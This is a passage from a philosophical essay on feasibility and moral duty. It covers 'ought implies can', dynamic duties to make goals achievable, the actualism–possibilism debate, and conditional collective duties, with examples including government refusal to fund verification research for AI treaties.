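Now suppose that the threat to the reef disappears and nothing else changes. Justice still requires Australia to act, and no opposing reason outweighs this, so it seems that Australia now ought to act, all things considered. But if whatever we ought to do, all things considered, must be feasible, then eradicating hierarchies has become feasible. This is absurd, because saving a reef does nothing to weaken an American threat.

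A defender of the combination could reply that infeasibility is itself a decisive reason against acting. Southwood rejects this. If he were paralysed, he argues, he wouldn't weigh his paralysis as a reason against taking up surfing, because it would be a mistake even to ask whether to take it up. The defender could instead build feasibility into the meaning of "all things considered". Southwood finds this unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain *why* this "ought" has a limit that the "ought" of justice lacks. He concludes that we have to give up one half of the combination, but he doesn't say which.

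He also suggests why it seemed attractive. "Justice requires" can state a condition, as in "being a bachelor requires being unmarried", or make a demand, as in "the law requires you to wear a seat belt". A society may plainly have to do something infeasible before it is perfectly just, but it doesn't follow that justice *demands* this of anyone. Anca Gheaus draws a similar distinction. On her account, Australia might have to close its offshore centres for asylum seekers this week for there to be justice, even if closing them that soon is infeasible and so justice can't require it.

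Gilabert thinks that Cohen's and Gheaus's accounts are both incomplete. Cohen separates the fundamental principles of justice, which we believe, from "rules of regulation", which we adopt in light of the facts and other values. Gilabert objects that this makes the rules sound optional, when we may have as much reason to follow one particular set of rules as to believe one particular set of principles. He says that Gheaus's account doesn't cover injustice in the prescriptive sense, though he doesn't claim that it is false. He thinks we need both evaluative and prescriptive judgments.

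This seems right. Even if feasibility limits every demand of justice, an evaluative judgment can still give people a reason to look for steps toward an infeasible arrangement, which weakens the argument against infeasible goals. But Southwood fairly objects to relying on evaluative judgments alone. Someone who says that Australia ought to close its centres this week usually means to criticise Australia, not just to describe a just world.

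### Unwilling or unable

The complaint is strongest when the only obstacle is that the people concerned don't want to act. In *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?*, Southwood describes Pecunia, a country that can't use progressive taxation to help its poor because its middle class can't bring itself to work as hard for less money. Southwood feels torn about whether the Pecunians ought to tax progressively anyway.

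In a simpler example from David Estlund, Bill dumps his rubbish by the road because it is easier than wrapping it up and leaving it at the kerb. He says he is too selfish to make himself stop, and wishes he had more willpower. Estlund thinks Bill is *able* to stop, since he would almost certainly succeed if he tried and didn't give up. So Bill's selfishness doesn't cancel the requirement to stop, even if he can't bring himself to do it.

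Gilabert agrees that Bill ought to stop, but disagrees about the reason. He thinks Bill *won't* stop, and that when we say he can't, we are only predicting his behaviour. A better example of someone who can't will to act is Pedro, who is so afraid of spiders that he can't even decide to brush one away from his helpless friend. Estlund sets phobias aside and allows that they may cancel a requirement. Gilabert adds that someone who can't will an act can't do it intentionally either, so a duty to act intentionally requires the ability to will the act as well as the ability to carry it out.

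Gilabert has the better account of these two cases. It also usefully implies that Pedro's phobia doesn't end his responsibilities. He may not have a duty to brush the spider away himself, but he can call for someone else to do it.

However, the line between can't and won't is not always clear. Southwood describes a procrastinator who agrees to review a paper for a journal and sits down with it every morning, but then gives up and does the crossword. Southwood counts him as unable to bring himself to finish, because being able to bring yourself to do something requires the capacity to decide on it, try, and keep trying. The journal's editor might say he just isn't trying hard enough.

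Southwood's own solution is to separate the "ought" we use in deciding what to do from the "ought" we use in holding people to account. He thinks only the first is limited by what people can bring themselves to do. A Pecunian minister planning next year's budget shouldn't rely on efforts taxpayers won't make, but a critic can still say the taxpayers are behaving badly. This explains why we feel torn about Pecunia without treating either reaction as a mistake.

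Governments that refuse to limit AI mostly resemble Bill. When a government says it can't sign a treaty because its supporters would object, it usually can sign but doesn't want to face their objections. A president who wants to sign but can't get the treaty through the legislature is in a different position. The legislature's refusal is an obstacle for the president, but it doesn't excuse the country, because the legislature is part of the country's government. Like Pedro, the president can also do other things, such as trying to persuade the legislators.

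### Obstacles people create for themselves

Suppose a woman borrows $1,000 on 1 January 2027 and promises to repay it on 1 March. On 20 February she has the money, but she loses it all at a casino. On 1 March she can't pay.

If duties require ability, she has no duty to pay on 1 March. Southwood accepts the parallel conclusion about decisions in the case of the burned book, where the man can no longer sensibly decide to return it, even though this is his own fault. But she still broke her duty when she gambled the money on 20 February, because the duty began when she took the loan and already gave her a reason not to gamble. The lender can blame her, and on 1 March she can still tell the lender what happened, hand over whatever she has left, and arrange to pay the rest later.

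A philosopher who rejects "ought implies can" will say that she ought to pay on 1 March as well. That may describe her failure more naturally, but it makes little practical difference, because both sides agree that she acted wrongly and must now make up for it as best she can.

Suppose that in 2027 a government refuses to fund any research into verifying limits on AI. In 2032 other countries offer it a treaty, and it declines, saying that no one can verify compliance. That may be true, and the government may be right not to sign, since a treaty that rivals can secretly break could be worse than none. But the lack of verification doesn't show that the government has done nothing wrong, just as the borrower's empty bank account doesn't show that she has done nothing wrong.

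The government differs from the borrower in two ways that help its case. She had promised to repay the money, whereas the government may never have promised to make a treaty possible. She also destroyed an ability she had, while the government failed to develop one it lacked. So critics have to show that it should have funded the research in 2027. They would need evidence that the limits were worth having, that the research had a reasonable chance of success, and that its cost was acceptable given the government's other expenses. If the research would have failed anyway, the refusal to fund it isn't why the treaty is unverifiable, though the government may still deserve criticism for not trying.

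If critics can show all this, the government's excuse covers only its failure to sign in 2032, not its inaction in 2027. The excuse also doesn't justify refusing to fund the research in 2032 if that research could make a treaty verifiable by 2037.

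## Duties to make a goal achievable

If people have dynamic duties toward goals that are not yet feasible, something must ground those duties. Gilabert uses the concept of power to explain what these duties are.

He defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Agents can also have power over their own power, which he calls "dynamic power". They have it when they can choose to change their circumstances in ways that make them more or less able to determine whether the outcome occurs. The language learner has no power to interpret for her colleague today, but she has dynamic power because she can enrol in a class. A dynamic duty is a duty to use dynamic power, usually to make a goal achievable or more achievable.

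Gilabert's historical example is the workers who campaigned for the vote. Without it, they had little power over the laws on pay, working hours and safety, but they could organise and press for a wider franchise. Once they had won the vote, they used it to press for basic social and economic rights. The example is unusually favourable in that the vote was worth having even if no labour law followed, whereas an evening class in Portuguese is worth much less to someone who never goes on to speak it.

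A dynamic duty can also require an agent to give up power. Gilabert suggests the example of eliminating nuclear arsenals, which is meant to take away states' ability to destroy other countries' cities. He also describes Celeste, the talented leader of a political party. After many years in charge, she has good reason to fear that she will become corrupt, so her cause may do better if she hands over to Delia, who is less gifted but less corruptible. Celeste can also work to change the party's rules so that later leaders face less temptation.

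### Two definitions

Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, define dynamic duties differently. On their definition, an agent with a dynamic duty to achieve a goal must first change the present circumstances into ones in which she has a duty to achieve it, and then achieve it. In their example, someone earns so little that giving $1,000 a month to the charity Oxfam would be too much to ask. She may still have a dynamic duty to find a better-paid job and then give the $1,000 a month. If she never finds the job, she violates the dynamic duty, but she doesn't violate a duty to give $1,000 a month, because she never had one.

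To see where the definitions disagree, suppose a health ministry can't vaccinate people in remote villages because the vaccine spoils in the heat. In 2027 the ministry builds a chain of cold stores. By 2030 it can reach every village, but the minister cancels the programme and spends the money on a stadium. On Gilabert's definition, the ministry fulfilled its dynamic duty in 2027 and broke an ordinary duty in 2030. On Southwood and Wiens's definition, it broke the dynamic duty as well, because that duty included vaccinating the villagers.

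The definitions also differ on steps that improve the odds without making success likely. Suppose the roads often flood, so the cold stores would raise the chance of reaching every village only from 10% to 30%. Gilabert's definition covers building them, because this makes the goal more achievable. The rival definition covers it only if the ministry would then have a duty to reach every village, and we might doubt that anyone has a duty to succeed at something they will probably fail to do.

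The Oxfam case fits Gilabert's definition poorly because the low earner already has the power to hand over the money. She lacks a way to do so without unreasonable sacrifice.

Gilabert's definition is more useful to an agent deciding what to do in 2027, because the ministry can do everything that definition requires that year. The other definition better reflects the duty's purpose, since cold stores that no one ever uses don't protect anybody.

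### A later duty and its necessary means

Neither definition explains why anyone has to take the step. If the ministry has no duty yet to vaccinate the villagers, it isn't obvious how it can have a duty to build cold stores for the sake of vaccinating them.

One answer is that the ministry does have a duty to vaccinate the villages, which binds it now but isn't due until later, like the language learner's duty to interpret. A duty to achieve something plausibly implies a duty to do whatever achieving it requires, as her duty to interpret implies a duty to take lessons. So if the ministry is already bound to vaccinate every village by 2030 and can't do so without cold stores, it has a duty to build them.

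This is the strictest of the available answers, but it covers only necessary steps. A radio campaign to tell villagers about the vaccine might help a lot, but if the ministry could succeed without the campaign, the duty doesn't extend to running it. If refrigerated lorries would work as well as cold stores, neither is necessary, and the ministry's duty is only to acquire one or the other.

The answer also requires that the agent already have a duty to achieve the goal, and agents often have no such duty. In the Oxfam case, the low earner would have a duty to give $1,000 a month if she had a better job, but that doesn't give her a reason to look for one, any more than the duty to keep promises gives people a reason to make them. If she ought to look for a better job, the reason has to be the good that her money would do.

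The answer also doesn't explain the duty to pick a card in the hope of drawing the jack of hearts, since it would be odd to call drawing the jack a duty.

### The expected value of the step

In the card case, what matters is the chance of saving the son. More generally, a step might be a duty because of the good it can be expected to do, which we can write roughly as:

*Value of the step = (rise in the goal's probability × value of the goal) + other effects − cost.*

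Suppose vaccinating every village would prevent 2,000 deaths and, for simplicity, vaccinating fewer would prevent none. A radio campaign that raised the chance of reaching every village from 30% to 35% would prevent 100 deaths on average (0.05 × 2,000). If spending the same money on a city hospital would prevent 40, the ministry has a strong reason to prefer the campaign. This answer therefore covers steps that are merely helpful, including very small ones.

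Gilabert recommends this kind of calculation for choosing among routes of political change, but would also include the harm done along the way and the risk of a catastrophic outcome. When no one can estimate the probabilities, he suggests that people might choose the route whose worst outcome is least bad if the stakes are extremely high, and the route whose best outcome is best if the stakes are low. He adds that ignorance is a soft constraint, so people may have a dynamic duty to do the research that would reduce it.

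But expected value seems to require too much as an account of duty. A retired engineer might save more lives by spending ten years running the cold stores than by doing anything else, but most people wouldn't think he had acted wrongly if he stayed at home. The calculation identifies the best thing he could do, and people don't usually have a duty to do that.

When the stakes are enormous, comparisons between actions can also depend on probabilities too small to estimate. A step that reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save, on average, about 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If the true figure is one in a billion, it would save eight. No one can tell which figure is right for a political campaign, but the first makes the campaign look far better than the radio broadcasts and the second makes it look far worse. So the badness of extinction can't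 by itself give people a duty to work for limits on AI if they have no idea whether a step would help.

### Rawls's natural duty of justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls argues that everyone has a "natural" duty of justice, which binds people whether or not they have promised anything. It requires them to support the just institutions they already live under and to "further just arrangements not yet established", at least when they can do so without sacrificing too much.

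The natural duty covers steps that are helpful but not strictly necessary, since these can also further an arrangement. Its limit on sacrifice also gives the right result for the engineer. He may have to sign a petition or spend an afternoon explaining how to maintain a cold store, but he doesn't have to give up ten years of his retirement.

One weakness is that the duty concerns only justice. If a disease has no cure and no one is to blame for that, funding research to find one would be good, but it is a stretch to say that the research furthers a just arrangement.

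The duty may also fail to tell individuals what to do. Many philosophers use it to connect what justice requires of a state with what it requires of a citizen when the state is unjust or doesn't exist. Valentini (2021) argues in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* that this strategy fails. She points out that principles of distributive justice bind large institutions such as the state. In the vaccination case, even if justice requires the state to vaccinate everyone, it's unclear what follows for a villager who has no vaccine, budget or influence over the ministry. At most she has to do something helpful, and the natural duty alone doesn't determine what or how much.

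The phrase "too much cost" is vague as well. *Response to my Critics* (Gilabert 2013), replying to the philosopher Colin Macleod, helps clarify it by distinguishing real moral costs from perceived ones. If a fair reform takes money from people who had no right to it, they will experience the loss as a cost, but it isn't a real moral cost. Losing time with one's family, or control over one's own life, can be. On this view, only real moral costs count against the justification of a reform, but perceived costs make it less feasible because they lead people to resist it.

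### The claims of people wronged in the meantime

The three answers so far largely leave out the people who suffer while the goal is out of reach. If villagers are dying of a disease that the ministry could have learned to prevent, they can say that the ministry is wronging them, not only that a good opportunity is going to waste.

In *Doing Our Best*, an article about climate justice, Tremblay D'Ettorre takes up a similar idea from Anca Gheaus. On this view, a calamity is a matter of justice, and not just bad luck, if people could have prevented it, could lessen its effects and could compensate its victims. This is especially clear if the people who could have prevented it didn't try.

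Such claims can persist even when people decide not to press them. Thaddeus Stevens, for example, was a Republican congressman who had campaigned for full equality for Black Americans. But he stopped demanding it in the debate over the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, because the demand might have broken up the coalition behind the amendment. The amendment passed with a clause that let Congress enforce it through legislation, which potentially made room for further reform. Gilabert thinks that Stevens chose rightly, but that the racists who blocked political equality still had a duty to support it. Black Americans also still had a claim to political equality, and that claim explains why Stevens and his allies couldn't treat the amendment as the end of the matter.

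Claims of this kind can support steps that are helpful but not necessary. If someone is trapped in a burning building, the people outside owe her any reasonable effort that might get her out, even if she might survive without it. Gilabert's own example is a campaign to make the Canadian government, which was giving around 0.3% of national income to fight global poverty, give the 0.7% it had pledged. Each campaigner might help, though no single one is necessary.

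However, a claim to help isn't always a claim to progress toward the larger goal. A villager who will die in 2028 gets nothing from a programme that starts in 2030. She can instead claim treatment now, and the ministry might have to choose between paying for it and building the cold stores sooner. The answer also doesn't cover goals that can go unmet without wronging anyone.

The four answers are more convincing together. Expected value helps identify the steps worth taking. The claims of the people affected, or justice, explain why it can be wrong not to take a step, and a limit on how much an agent must sacrifice explains why the engineer may stay at home. When an agent has already committed itself to the goal, the necessary steps become stricter duties, which it can't drop just because something else would do slightly more good.

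If the government that refuses to fund research into verifying limits on AI has promised limits worth having, funding that research is one of these stricter duties. If it has promised nothing, the case against its refusal is weaker and depends partly on whether unrestrained development exposes people to risks they can fairly object to.

### Trying, approximating and a hopeless case

Dynamic duties are one of several kinds of duty people can have toward a goal they may never reach. For example, a citizen might want her government to end a harsh policy toward refugees.

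- She might have a duty to *try* to end it, for example by petitioning ministers. On the account that Southwood and Wiens use, trying means acting with the intention of giving yourself at least some chance of success.
- She might have a duty to *approximate* the goal, which means achieving something sufficiently similar to it, such as a policy that exempts most of the refugees.
- She might have a *dynamic* duty to change public opinion, so that a later government could end the policy.

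A duty to try requires pursuing the goal itself, whereas a dynamic duty may involve years of work before anyone attempts the goal. A duty to approximate the goal produces something valuable now, but someone can fulfil it after giving up on the goal. A person with a dynamic duty can't give up on the goal, although her work may produce nothing valuable until much later.

Southwood and Wiens argue that none of these duties fits the most desperate cases. They imagine a repressive regime has sentenced a woman to death by stoning for adultery and will kill her in 12 hours. The regime wants to demonstrate its independence and won't change its mind, and any attempt to free her would make the guards kill her at once. We know we can't save her, but Southwood and Wiens think we might still have a duty not to give up on saving her, and that simply accepting her death would be a way of acquiescing in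 the injustice.

They argue that we can't have a duty to try to save her, because it is irrational to intend to give yourself a chance of doing something you know you have no chance of doing. We can't have a duty to approximate saving her either, because no outcome within our reach is similar enough. They also reject a duty to do our part, since that depends on what other people will do.

A dynamic duty fails because it requires a step that would make the goal achievable later, and no such step exists. We cannot save her in our present circumstances or in any we could bring about in the next 12 hours.

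### Devoting oneself to the unattainable

Southwood and Wiens propose that we can have a duty to *devote ourselves* to saving her. Devoting yourself to a goal, in their sense, involves three things:

- you value achieving it;
- you do things because of that value;
- you believe that the things you do help to achieve the goal, or would help if it were feasible.

Protesting, lobbying foreign governments and writing to the regime's leaders all qualify, unlike holding a vigil, because they might save her if the regime were open to persuasion.

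The duty also depends on the distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting happiness means bringing about more of it, while honouring a person's worth means showing that you respect it, which you can do even if your action changes nothing. Southwood and Wiens argue that only reasons to honour a value can support a duty to devote yourself to something hopeless. If you want to promote the avoidance of animal suffering but know you can't end factory farming, it makes sense to reduce the suffering instead. But they think that protesting against the execution, or doing something similar, may be the only way to fully honour the woman's status as a person.

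This explains how someone could have a demanding duty toward a goal she has no chance of achieving, even if ought implies can. But there are reasons to doubt that the case supports it.

Part of the intuition may come from other goals. A protest might make the next execution less likely, or strengthen a movement that one day brings down the regime. If so, we can have an ordinary dynamic duty to protest to help end such executions, not to save this woman. To exclude that explanation, we have to imagine a protest that can't affect anything. Suppose a man living alone writes a letter to the regime, knowing that a clerk will burn it unread. It's much less clear that he has a duty to write it, or that writing it honours the woman more than a vigil would.

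The idea of "favourable conditions" also needs a limit. Breaking into the prison would be an excellent way to save her if the guards were asleep, but in the actual case it would get her killed sooner. Southwood and Wiens can reply that breaking in is not a fitting way to honour her. This seems right, but then what happens in the actual world determines whether an act of devotion is good or terrible.

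They do accept that other reasons can outweigh a duty of devotion. If holding out for eradicating racial discrimination completely would prevent us from greatly reducing it, we should reduce it. We may still owe an explanation to the people who continue to suffer discrimination. Not every broken commitment calls for devotion, either. Someone who carelessly misses the last flight to his best friend's wedding should make amends rather than keep acting as if he could get there.

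Political efforts are rarely certain to fail. Trying is rational even when the chance of success is small, and with more time, people can usually take steps to improve that chance. Duties of devotion therefore add little where the obstacles are soft. They would also do little for someone who was sure that no AI treaty could ever succeed. The usual case for limits on AI is that they would prevent harm, and preventing harm means promoting a value, so on Southwood and Wiens's account this person would have reason to look for other ways to reduce the harm.

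### When no one knows whether the goal is attainable

People don't know whether most ambitious political goals can be achieved. Kant thought that this uncertainty doesn't excuse anyone from working toward them. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that we have a duty to work toward perpetual peace, a permanent end to war between states, even if nothing suggests that it is likely, as long as no one can prove it impossible. This duty doesn't require us to believe that peace will come. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he remarked that past failures don't justify abandoning even a technical aim, such as flying by balloon, let alone a moral one.

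Kant in effect puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to give up. This is reasonable for a goal as important as peace, given how often people have wrongly called things impossible. But no one can prove that most far-fetched schemes are impossible either, so the lack of a proof can't be the reason to pursue peace. For Kant, the reason is mainly that morality forbids war. His argument also leaves open how much a government should spend on a goal with a 1% chance of success compared with one that has a 50% chance, which scalar feasibility helps to answer.

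Tremblay D'Ettorre defends a similar duty for climate change and concludes that we should reject feasibility constraints on climate justice. The article cites a 2022 United Nations estimate that existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming, far above the Paris Agreement's limits of 1.5 to 2°C. It also discusses a dilemma from Kyle Whyte. If powerful governments cut emissions as fast as possible, they are likely to push through projects that harm Indigenous peoples. If they first repair their relations with those peoples, they will act too late to keep warming below 1.5°C. Whyte nevertheless thinks they should pursue both aims urgently.

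Tremblay D'Ettorre takes two approaches from Gheaus, which are to recognize a duty to make infeasible goals feasible and to use an ideal to motivate other worthwhile changes. A third approach, from Kathryn Norlock, is to accept that ending a great injustice may be hopeless and do our best to reduce suffering anyway. Tremblay D'Ettorre prefers this third approach because people who must keep lowering their goals to fit what is feasible may despair and burn out. Norlock recommends replacing some of the goals that would end injustice with hopes for goals that help people live well under it, but Tremblay D'Ettorre wants to keep the original goals as obligations.

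The case for a duty to keep working on climate change is strong, but it doesn't require us to reject every feasibility constraint. In the article, "infeasible" means highly unlikely, not impossible, so a defender of "ought implies can" can agree that governments have duties toward such goals. Whyte's dilemma even looks like a good example of a dynamic duty. Governments can start now to build the trust and consent procedures that would let them act quickly later without overriding anyone, while cutting the emissions they can already cut fairly. If warming passes 1.5°C for good, that limit is lost, but governments can still have a duty to keep warming below 1.6°C.

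The point about burnout is less persuasive. It relies on Norlock's philosophical argument rather than studies of activists, and holding on to a target that gets further away every year might be just as exhausting as revising it. Tremblay D'Ettorre also suggests that committing to infeasible ends is worthwhile because it develops good moral practices. Even if that's true, it seems to be the wrong kind of reason. Southwood and Wiens give the example of intending to meet a deadline because having the intention will make you less late. That is a reason to have the intention, but not to meet the deadline. Similarly, a government should cut emissions because warming harms people, not to improve its own character.

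### What defeats a dynamic duty

A permanent hard constraint on the goal voids the duty, but only if it blocks every route to the goal, not just the one people have tried. Gilabert complains that critics often dismiss socialism because central planning was inefficient and oppressive, even though other institutions, such as a market economy in which every citizen holds shares in firms, might serve the same principles. A constraint can also arise later. If we had heard about the woman's case a year earlier, when there was still time to put pressure on the regime, we would have had a dynamic duty to save her from execution.

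**Excessive burden.** A step can place too great a burden on the person who takes it, as ten years at the cold stores would for the engineer, or on other people. Gilabert warns that "one step backward, two steps forward" is sometimes unacceptable because it violates some people's basic rights now for the sake of later benefits. An excessive burden usually rules out a particular step, not the whole duty. The low earner may have no duty to take a better-paid job if it would mean leaving a sick parent, but she might still have a duty to ask her present employer for a raise.

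A step toward a bad goal might still be worth taking for another reason. For example, someone who thinks a ban on advanced AI would be a mistake could support research into verification because it would also help enforce more modest rules.

The hardest cases are those where people aren't sure whether the goal is worth having. Doubt about feasibility can make a step toward a good goal worth very little, but doubt about whether the goal is good can make the goal's expected value a reason not to take the step. Suppose an official thinks a treaty would have a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 200 units of harm. On average the treaty is worth −20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), so a step that made it 10 percentage points more likely would be worth −2, even if it took no money or effort. Before she works to make the treaty achievable, she has reason to find out more about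 what it would do, or to look for a version that would do less harm if she turned out to be wrong.

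## When success depends on later choices and other people

Most steps toward a distant goal are useful only if someone takes the later steps. If a health ministry builds cold stores for vaccines and the next minister cancels the vaccinations, the money would have done more good in a city hospital. So an agent who could complete a long plan, but probably won't, has to decide whether to start it.

### Professor Procrastinate

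Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem through one example, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter examined in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper the student will soon present to an employer.

- If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer.
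- If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer.
- If she accepts and doesn't write it, the student will get no offer.

The professor is able to write the review. But if she accepts, she will freely keep putting it off and never write it.

According to *possibilism*, she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action she could carry out. According to *actualism*, she ought to decline, because things would actually turn out better if she declined than if she accepted. The two sides can agree about everything she is able to do and still disagree about whether she may treat her own future failure as a fact to plan around.

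The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. It implies that the professor has a duty to accept even if she is sure she won't write the review and missing it would cost the student's life. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write it. They add that a friend who knows her habits should advise her to decline, even though she ought to accept. Fred Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If he ought to turn right, we shouldn't tell him to. But the professor may know her habits as well as her friend does, and then only the conditional duty helps her decide how to answer the student.

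The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own faults. Suppose a murderer could kill no one today and no one tomorrow, but if he doesn't kill one person today, he will kill ten tomorrow. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today.

Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and either way he could give money to charity tomorrow. Both plans are equally good, so possibilism permits him to play games. But he will give the money only if he reads Singer first. Many of the steps that dynamic duties require are like Andy's reading. They aren't strictly necessary, but no one will follow through without them.

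Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they hold that the professor ought to decline *and* that she ought to accept and write. She can't do both, but they point out that if she did accept and write, it would no longer be true that she would fail, so the duty to decline would disappear. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, objects that this doesn't work if she is only very likely to fail. Even if she does write the review, it was still true when she accepted that she would probably fail, so she had a decisive reason to decline. The post concludes that she ought to decline, and that there are no reasons for or against whole sequences of actions, because no one can perform a sequence at will. Declining is good advice for today's reply to the student, but the claim about sequences goes too far, because people make promises that take years to keep, and others can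 fairly complain if they stop halfway.

### What an agent can secure now

*Securitism* is a middle view that counts only the courses of action an agent can secure now. In Douglas Portmore's version, this roughly means that she would follow through if she formed the right intentions now, with attitudes she is permitted to have.

Suppose two professors would each agree to write a review and then not write it. The first would fail because she intends to deceive the student, but she would write the review if she decided today to do so. Under securitism, she should accept and write it. The second would put the work off next week even if she sincerely resolved today to do it, so she should decline. This improves on simple actualism because people can't excuse themselves by citing an intention they could drop right now.

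The main objection to Portmore's view is that it still excuses people whose faults are too deep for a resolution to fix. In a case from Jacob Ross, Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers are going to corrupt her. In five years she will be able to avoid killing anyone, but no intention she can form today would ensure that she does. The best she can secure today is that she kills one person instead of two. Portmore's view therefore recommends today a future in which she kills one person, but forbids that killing when the time comes.

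Governments are often in a milder version of Sally's position, because they can't fully bind their successors. A government that can secure only a small cut in emissions for 2035 should plan its sea defences on that assumption, but it shouldn't conclude that the government of 2035 will be obliged to make only a small cut.

### The odds of following through

People rarely know for certain what they will do later. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative to both actualism and possibilism on which the future is open. A simple way to allow for uncertainty is to give each outcome a value. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting and failing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the professor writes the review once she has accepted, then:

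*Expected value of accepting = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p.*

This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 50%. If she has a 30% chance of writing the review, accepting is worth 3, so she should decline. If she has a 70% chance, accepting is worth 7, so she should accept.

The cut-off changes with the stakes. If accepting and failing were worth −20, she would need a chance of more than 83%. She might also want better odds if the student is in a poor position to take risks. Gilabert makes this point about strikers who can demand a 20% raise, which they probably won't get, or a 10% raise, which they probably will. If they are severely deprived, that is a reason to demand only 10%.

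Higher stakes sometimes seem to have the opposite effect. In *Non-ideal accessibility* (2012), Lawford-Smith supposes that she has a 40% chance of finishing a marathon if she tries. She thinks she has no duty to run it to raise $1,000 for charity, but would have one if a kidnapper were going to torture and kill her four closest friends unless she finished. She therefore requires a lower chance of success when more is at stake.

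The two results are consistent because failure does more harm in one case than in the other. If Lawford-Smith collapses halfway through the marathon, her friends are no worse off than if she had stayed at home, but if the professor accepts and fails, the student is worse off than if the professor had declined. A small chance of success is therefore a much better reason to start when a failed attempt does little harm.

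The professor could also promise half the review by Friday and arrange for a colleague to take over if she misses that deadline. Suppose this raises her chance of finishing from 30% to 60%, and that the colleague's late comments would be worth 4. The arrangement is then worth 7.6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4), which is better than declining. Political steps can also make follow-through more likely and preserve some value without it. A law can schedule the next vote, and cold stores that also supply a local clinic are useful even if the vaccination programme never starts.

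### What a predictable failure excuses

Declining may be the professor's best choice and still leave her open to criticism. Baker's *Knowing Yourself* discusses Bob, a tennis player so angry after losing a match that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. He could shake hands peacefully, but he won't. It seems clear that he should walk away, but his opponent can still be annoyed at his rudeness, and "I would have hit you" is a weak justification.

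Baker thinks that ordinary morality contains three claims that can't all be true:

1. If you would do something wrong in a situation, that is a decisive reason to avoid it, as long as you sacrifice nothing more important.
2. If you have a decisive reason to do something, you are justified in doing it.
3. You can't justify doing something wrong by pointing out that you would otherwise freely have done something worse.

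The second claim is the best one to give up. Bob has a decisive reason to walk away, but that doesn't settle whether his opponent has a complaint. Baker thinks we can reject the claim when someone can't meet all of his obligations, but not in Bob's case, because Bob could meet all of his by shaking hands calmly. But his opponent has a complaint precisely because Bob could do better. Southwood's distinction between deciding what to do and holding people to account fits this case well.

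Past failures can be evidence that someone will fail again. Lawford-Smith imagines that the professor has an assistant who turns down requests for book reviews because the professor never completes them. It would be odd if the assistant could use that record and the professor couldn't. But Lawford-Smith counts only failures that happened despite an effort to succeed. A man who drops litter because he can't be bothered to find a bin hasn't shown that he is unable to use one. On this standard, a government that has missed its aid target for ten years without ever budgeting the money has very little evidence that it can't meet the target.

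### Whether Celeste should step down

Celeste, Gilabert's talented but corruptible party leader, faces a choice like the professor's when she considers handing over to Delia, but more is at stake for other people.

Suppose Celeste would do 10 units of good if she stayed honest, Delia would do 7, and either would do none if she became corrupt. If Celeste has a 40% chance of staying honest and Delia has a 90% chance, keeping Celeste would produce 4 units of good on average and choosing Delia would produce 6.3. A possibilist would say that Celeste ought to stay and remain honest, since she can. But the party members, who have to live with the result, have good reason to prefer Delia.

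Celeste also has less reason than the professor to rely on a resolution. The professor will know next week that she hasn't written the review, but corruption can change how Celeste judges her own conduct, so she may still think she is honest. If she wants to stay, she needs checks that don't depend on her own judgment, such as a fixed term or outside auditors. If these raised her chance of staying honest to 70%, keeping her would be worth 7, slightly more than choosing Delia.

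### Doing one's part

The professor and Celeste are predicting their own behaviour, but with most political goals an agent has to predict what other people will do, which makes the excuse more defensible. Lawford-Smith accepts the common view that if I can act only when you do, and you won't, I have no duty to act.

*Precis of Utopophobia*, by David Estlund, applies the professor's problem to a whole society. Suppose a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with them, but wouldn't comply if it built them. Estlund thinks it arguably ought not to build them. However, he regards this as a secondary requirement, which exists only because the society is violating the main one, to build and comply. A single official is in a different position, because the other citizens' non-compliance isn't her fault and she has to plan around it.

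One possible answer is that each person should just do her part. Southwood and Wiens define doing your part as doing something that would contribute to the outcome if others performed complementary actions. A violinist does her part in Beethoven's Ninth Symphony by playing the first violin part. No one can end racism alone, but each of us can avoid racist behaviour, object to it in others and support those who fight it.

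But doing your part can be useless or harmful if other people don't do theirs. Estlund gives the example of two surgeons. One is supposed to cut out part of a patient's vital organ and the other to stitch the wound, but the second has gone to play golf. The patient will die relatively painlessly if the first surgeon does nothing, but in agony if she makes the cut, so she clearly shouldn't make it.

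To judge the excuse "others won't do their part", we need to know what the act would achieve alone. A violinist who plays without the rest of the orchestra doesn't produce a symphony, but does no harm. A surgeon who cuts without the rest of the team makes things worse, so the surgeon has an excellent excuse for not starting. The excuse is a poor one for staying silent after a racist remark, because objecting may do some good even if no one else joins in.

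### Conditional duties and duties to organise

Southwood and Wiens suggest that the surgeon may have a *conditional* duty, which applies only if enough others also do their part. Conditional duties avoid pointless sacrifices, but they can leave everyone waiting. Suppose that ten companies each catch 20 tonnes of fish a year from the same stock, which will recover if the total catch falls to 100 tonnes and will collapse otherwise. If only one company halves its catch, the total is still 190 tonnes, so the stock collapses and the company has lost half its income for nothing. If all ten halve their catch, the stock recovers. Each company might sincerely accept a duty to halve its catch if the other nine do. All ten could then wait for the others, and the stock would collapse without any company having broken its duty.

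So someone has to act before the condition is met. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that we can sometimes blame a random collection of strangers for failing to act together, for example when passengers on an underground train watch an attack that several of them could easily stop. She thought that if it isn't obvious what they should do, we may still be able to blame them for not forming a group that could decide.

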